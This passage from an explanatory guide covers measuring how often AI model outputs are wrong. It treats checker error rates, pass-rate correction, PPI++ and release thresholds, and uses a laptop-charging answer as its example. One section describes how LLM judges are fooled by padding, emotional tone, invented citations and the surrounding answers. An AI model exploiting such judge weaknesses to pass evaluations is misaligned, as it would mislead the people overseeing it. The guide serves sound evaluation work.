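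| Samples contradict each other | Useful, unless the user left out a detail such as the laptop model | Useful only for the factual parts |
| Low token probability or stated confidence | Weak if there are several fixes | Little use, because no single answer is right |
| Ratings | Weak, because people may rate advice before trying it | Useful, if the developer records who gave them |
| Corrections and repeated questions | Useful | Useful, but many express a personal preference |
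| Confirmed resolution | The most useful | Rarely applies |

For troubleshooting, an assistant can ask about the symptom some time after its reply. "Does the battery now charge past 80 percent?" is a better question than "Was this helpful?" because the user can answer it by looking at the screen. The user's answer is still weaker evidence than an outcome check on a test machine. For subjective tasks, what people do with the output can supplement their ratings. A user who sends a draft email unchanged was probably satisfied, but may have been in a hurry.

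The review should also include random replies that no signal flagged, or the developer will never find the mistakes that the model repeats and users fail to notice. Suppose the signals flag 200 of 1,000 replies. The developer reviews 60 of these and finds 30 wrong, then reviews 40 random unflagged replies and finds 4 wrong. The estimated number of wrong replies is

200 × 30/60 + 800 × 4/40 = 100 + 80 = 180

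or 18 percent. Simply dividing the 34 errors by the 100 reviewed replies would give 34 percent, because flagged replies make up most of the review. In this example, nearly half of all the errors are in replies that no signal flagged.

### Signals about the charging answer

Suppose the developer samples the charging answer ten times and also reads what users wrote after receiving it.

| Statement | Ten samples | Users | Priority for review |
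|---|---|---|---|
| S1: a setting limits the charge | All agree | No complaints | Low |
| S2: switch it off in the power app | Some give another route, none contradict it | Several confirm that it worked | Low |
| S3: same setting in the firmware menu | Six say it is there, four say an update removed it | "There is no such entry" | High |
| S4: if that fails, update the firmware | All agree | Two ask the same question again after updating | Medium |
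| S5: the limit slows ageing | All agree | No complaints | Medium, because users would not notice an error |
| S6: leave the limit on at a desk | Seven agree, three advise switching it off | Mixed ratings | None for accuracy |

The samples contradict each other about S3 because the answer depends on the firmware version. Adding the version to the question and sampling again would show whether the assistant can identify which versions have the menu entry. For S4, the reviewer should find out whether the two users had switched off the limit first. For S5, neither the agreement between samples nor the lack of complaints is much evidence, so the developer still needs a battery test.

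## Measuring how often the checker is wrong and deciding what to do

Indirect signals help a developer choose which outputs to review, but a checker still has to decide whether each output is right. Outcome checks, support checkers, LLM judges and human reviewers all make mistakes, so the share of outputs a checker passes is not the share that are right. Testing the checker on outputs with known labels shows how much the two shares differ.

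### Testing a checker on labeled outputs

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the product gives its users. Memorable failures or easy cases would make the sample unrepresentative.
2. Have qualified people label each output right or wrong. They need the written criteria and the evidence, but they should not see the checker's verdict, because a "pass" might make them look less carefully.
3. Run the checker on the same outputs, with the same instructions and documents it will have in use.
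4. Calculate the true-positive rate (TPR) and the true-negative rate (TNR).

The developer should not adjust the checker's instructions using this sample and then report results from the same sample. If the raters disagree because their tastes differ, there is no single label to test the checker against.

If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten wrong ones, which is too few for a good estimate of the TNR. Labeling mostly rejected outputs finds errors faster, but it leaves out many of the wrong outputs that the checker passed and so makes the TNR look too high. The developer can either keep sampling at random or sample passed and rejected outputs separately and weight each group by its share of all outputs.

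When most outputs are right, overall agreement can even rank a useless checker above a useful one. Suppose a checker has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60, and 95 percent of the product's outputs are right. The checker agrees with people on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325

or 93 percent of outputs. A program that passed everything would agree on 95 percent.

LLM judges often make one kind of error more than the other. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias", a high true positive rate with a low true negative rate, and finds that a standard vote among several judges does not remove it. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one judge, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another. Fanar also refused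 to judge many of the violations because of its safety filter. A developer should count refusals separately, since dropping them can remove the hardest cases from the test.

### Correcting the pass rate

The observed pass rate includes right outputs that the checker passes and wrong outputs that it fails to catch:

observed pass rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

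true rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges. (This is Chungpa Lee. Another Lee led *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*.) If the checker above passes 80 percent of outputs, the estimate is

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

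so about 73 percent are right. For 1,000 outputs, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 691 | 109 | 800 |
| Checker rejects | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 outputs the checker passed, 109 are wrong, so users would see an error rate of about 14 percent if the product showed them only passed outputs.

The raw pass rate can also be too low. With these error rates, this happens when more than 89 percent of outputs are right, because the checker then wrongly rejects more outputs than it wrongly passes. When fewer than 89 percent are right, the raw pass rate is too high.

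### Sampling error

The corrected rate is uncertain because the pass rate, the TPR and the TNR all come from samples. Let p be the pass rate over n outputs and θ the corrected rate. If people have labeled m₁ right outputs and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the checker judged 1,000 outputs and people labeled another 200, finding 145 right and 55 wrong. The estimated share of right outputs has a standard error of 0.047, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 64 to 82 percent. Running the checker on a million outputs would narrow the interval only to 65 to 81 percent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

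The share of those 200 labels that people marked right gives a more precise estimate by itself, with an interval of 66 to 79 percent. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal TPR and TNR and unlimited outputs to process needs both rates to be at least 85 percent when half the outputs are right, and at least 93 percent when nine in ten are. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. A weaker checker can still help stop individual bad answers.

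A method called PPI++ combines both sources, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*:

estimate = share people marked right + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled outputs − pass rate on labeled outputs)

λ is a weight chosen to reduce the sampling error, and it is close to 0 for a poor judge. Suppose people marked 73 percent of the labeled outputs right, the checker passed 82 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest, and λ is 0.68. The estimate is 0.73 + 0.68 × (0.80 − 0.82), or about 72 percent.

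A random sample can contain no errors even when some outputs are wrong. If a share w of outputs is wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n random outputs is (1 − w)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when w is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the upper limit on w at 95 percent confidence. After 300 replies without a dangerous instruction, the true rate could still be 1 percent. A checker that caught all 30 wrong outputs in its test could still miss one in ten.

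### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works if the share of right outputs changes, as long as the TPR and TNR stay the same. But both rates can change even if the checker doesn't. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of wrong statements about menus and 30 percent of wrong statements about battery ageing. If the wrong statements are split evenly between the two topics, its TNR is 0.60. If users start asking mostly about ageing, the TNR falls towards 0.30.

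A new model can cause the same problem if its errors are harder to spot. Fiedler used two LLM judges to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
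| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models, the correction made a wrong comparison worse. Using separate rates for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. The main cause was that the judges graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so a value near zero magnifies every mistake. A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 is another warning sign.

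Using the same correction for two models can rank them wrongly even when the judges' error rates for them are similar. On mathematics questions, those error rates were not clearly different and the true gap between the models was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction produced gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points in the wrong direction.

According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the risk of reporting a difference between systems that does not exist can be highest when a judge's agreement with people on rating scales is "almost perfect". This may be because even a slight preference for one system becomes statistically significant over thousands of outputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that after a change of task, a judge that reports probabilities may still rank answers correctly while its probabilities become unusable.

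The developer should therefore label a new sample whenever the model, judge, instructions, documents or kinds of questions users ask change. Repeating the test periodically also helps, because providers sometimes update a hosted judge without notice.

### Known faults of LLM judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven LLM judges and eight decision models, which return probabilities. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers changed something that should not matter. The researchers also sent the original pair again to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted those changes. They called a judge biased only if the remaining effect was clearly above 5 verdicts in 100.

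| Change | Biased LLM judges from 2026 | Biased decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 0 of 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 0 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Name a famous model as the worse answer's author | 0 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Pad the better answer with extra words | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Other faults have not improved. An emotional tone still affects both kinds of judge, and rewriting the better answer in such a tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut accuracy from 66 to 41 percent, while adding one to the worse answer raised it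 to 81 percent. The models seem to favor answers without these citations, which may be reasonable because some of the citations were implausible.

Decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as LLM judges, but the two tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, so one is not an independent check on the other. Asking a decision model in both orders and averaging its probabilities removes the effect of order.

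The effects of length are less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The studies measured different things, since a naturally longer answer may include useful detail, while padding adds only words. A developer can test a judge for length bias by padding some of the product's own answers.

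Repeating a judgment does not reveal a bias that is the same every time. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 but chose the answer in the same position 69 percent of the time. A judge that does well on one benchmark may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

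A judge's rating can also depend on the other answers it sees. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, first on its own and then alongside six other responses that were all correct, all wrong or mixed. The researchers estimated how much these responses shifted each judge's ratings. A positive effect means the judge gave higher ratings beside correct responses and lower ones beside wrong responses, and a negative effect means the reverse.

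| Judge | Effect on one benchmark |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 |

These effects are changes in log-odds, not in rating points. When a response was shown beside six correct ones, Mistral's odds of giving it a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.9 (e^0.637), while Gemma's fell by 28 percent. Averaging the judges would hide these opposite effects. The effect can also vary with the questions. Qwen's was near zero here but +0.46 on another benchmark. Four of the judges are small, old models, so current ones may be less affected. If a judge has to see several answers, it is safer to have it rate each one alone first.

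Guerra and colleagues also tested whether the four small judges could recognize answers known to be correct. The judges gave a 4 or 5 to 73.3 percent of them without a reference answer and 97.5 percent with one. The reference made the task easy because it was the same text as the answer. Without it, the judges had to rely on their own knowledge and underrated more than a quarter of the correct answers. LLM judges also often miss repaired answers, so a developer should include some in the labeled sample.

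### How teams evaluate their products

Interviews that van der Maden and colleagues conducted from February to May 2025 show that everyday practice is far from this kind of measurement. The researchers identified ten practices.

| Practice | What teams do | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Try prompts and read the replies | 12 |
| User feedback | Collect ratings and watch people use the product | 17 |
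| Expert evaluation | Work with lawyers or other specialists | 15 |
| Automated tests | Use similarity scores, leaderboards or LLM judges | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turn "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Pick numbers the team can explain or act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Turn one-off tests into a shared system | 11 |
| Agreeing on goals | Hold workshops about what to measure | 13 |
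| Documenting methods | Save definitions, prompts and labeled examples | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Ask for time, money and early involvement | 10 |

Only three participants actively used LLM judges. Teams still inspect outputs informally, partly because it is quick and needs no test set. General benchmarks provide little information about a particular product, users disagree about what is good, and learning a new evaluation tool can take more time than it saves. Some teams inspect outputs more systematically. For example, one participant working on a writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters and marked the replies in a spreadsheet.

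Van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams need help making informal inspection systematic rather than help replacing it. Their argument is convincing for finding new kinds of fault, since a person may notice a patronizing tone that no test covers. But teams cannot tell from informal inspection how common a fault is, because the inspector chooses the prompts and reads few replies.

Seventeen participants had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked colleagues what they would do if the groundedness score fell to 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product, but got no answer. Another pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten does not show what caused it. The study recruited participants through professional networks and relied on their descriptions of their own work, so the counts do not estimate how common these practices are in the industry.

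An earlier Microsoft study, summarized by van der Maden and colleagues, found similar habits in 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams spent 76.6 percent of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms. These figures are older and come from one large company.

### Finding the cause of an error

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change. A developer can apply this to a set of saved failures, starting with the checker, because a faulty checker would make the other tests unreliable.

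| Part | Change only this | Sign that the fault is here |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Have a qualified person grade the same reply | The person marks it right |
| Question | Add the missing laptop model, version or date | The new reply is right |
| Retrieval | Supply the passage that contains the answer | The new reply is right |
| Prompt | Rewrite the instructions | The new reply is right |
| Model | Give the same input to a stronger model | The new reply is right |

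After each test, the developer should restore the original setting. Replies vary and a single right one may be luck, so each version needs several runs. A rise from 2 right replies in 10 to 9 in 10 is good evidence that the change helped. If no single change works, there may be two faults, and the developer can keep the correct passage in place and change the prompt as well.

Suppose this process traces 50 apparent failures to 8 checker mistakes, 6 incomplete questions, 21 retrieval failures, 7 prompt faults and 5 model errors, with 3 left unexplained. Improving retrieval would help most, and a more expensive model would fix few of them.

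A repair can also break replies that used to be right, so the developer should test it on a fresh random sample too. If a new prompt fixes 12 replies and breaks 5, the net gain is 7 correct replies. But if the prompt made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 14 percent of the time, so the developer needs more examples.

### Deciding whether to release

The tolerated error rate should depend on the harm an error can do, and the team should set it before seeing the results. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit B and a wrong one causes a harm H. Showing answers is worthwhile on average only if the share of wrong ones is below

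B / (B + H)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, releasing answers is worthwhile only when fewer than 10 percent of them are wrong. In the worked example, 14 percent of the answers the checker passes are wrong, so they are not good enough to release. The table compares releasing them with three alternatives for the same 1,000 questions.

| Choice | Answers shown | Wrong | Share wrong |
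|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything the checker passes | 800 | 109 | 14% |
| Have a person review those 800 | 713 | 22 | 3% |
| Make the assistant abstain more often | 536 | 27 | 5% |
| Answer only questions about well-documented laptops | 537 | 24 | 4% |

The second row applies if the reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones. In the third, a stricter threshold lowers the TPR to 0.70 and raises the TNR to 0.90, so the assistant withholds 218 right answers. The fourth applies if 600 questions concern well-documented laptops, 90 percent of the answers to them are right, and the checker's error rates stay the same.

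Human review suits cases where errors are serious and there are few outputs to review, but the developer must measure the reviewers' mistakes too. Abstaining works well if users can easily get help elsewhere. Narrowing the task is best when most of the errors are in one subject.

Reviewing only uncertain verdicts takes less work than reviewing them all. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mentions Trust or Escalate, a method that uses labeled examples to decide when a verdict needs a second judge. Lukassen and colleagues found some support for this approach in decision models. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30 percent of verdicts given a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. But adding an emotional tone or a citation to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the confident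 ones.

Rare but dangerous errors need their own limit, because many helpful answers do not make up for a battery fire. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer needs to check about 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find none that are dangerous.

### Combining the checks on the charging answer

The table combines the checks from earlier sections, with invented results.

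| Statement | Checks | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: a setting limits the charge | Test laptop, manual | The limit is on, and the manual describes it | Keep it and cite the manual |
| S2: switch it off in the power app | Test laptop, manual, user reports | The battery charges past 80 percent, also after a restart | Keep it and cite the manual |
| S3: same setting in the firmware menu | Two firmware versions, manual, release note, ten samples | True before version 2, false from version 2 | Give the versions, or ask which one the user has |
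| S4: if that fails, update the firmware | Second laptop with a firmware fault, support page, repeated questions | The update fixes that fault, but two users installed it before trying S2 | Keep it last and make the order clearer |
| S5: the limit slows ageing | Battery tests, citation check | The tests support it, but the cited page does not mention it | Replace the citation |
| S6: leave the limit on at a desk | Rubric, separate votes by desk workers and travelers | 6 of 8 points, and the two groups differ | Mention the shorter battery life away from the charger |

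Requiring replies to pass every check can block many good ones. Suppose a reply makes five factual statements, and each has its own check that passes correct statements 95 percent of the time (a TPR of 0.95). If the checks' mistakes are independent, a fully correct reply passes all five only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Repairing or removing the statement that failed is better than withholding the whole reply.

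With these repairs, the developer could release the answer for laptop models on which someone has tested the steps. If the assistant cannot read the firmware version, it should ask the user for it before mentioning the firmware menu. For untested models, it should pass the question to support staff.
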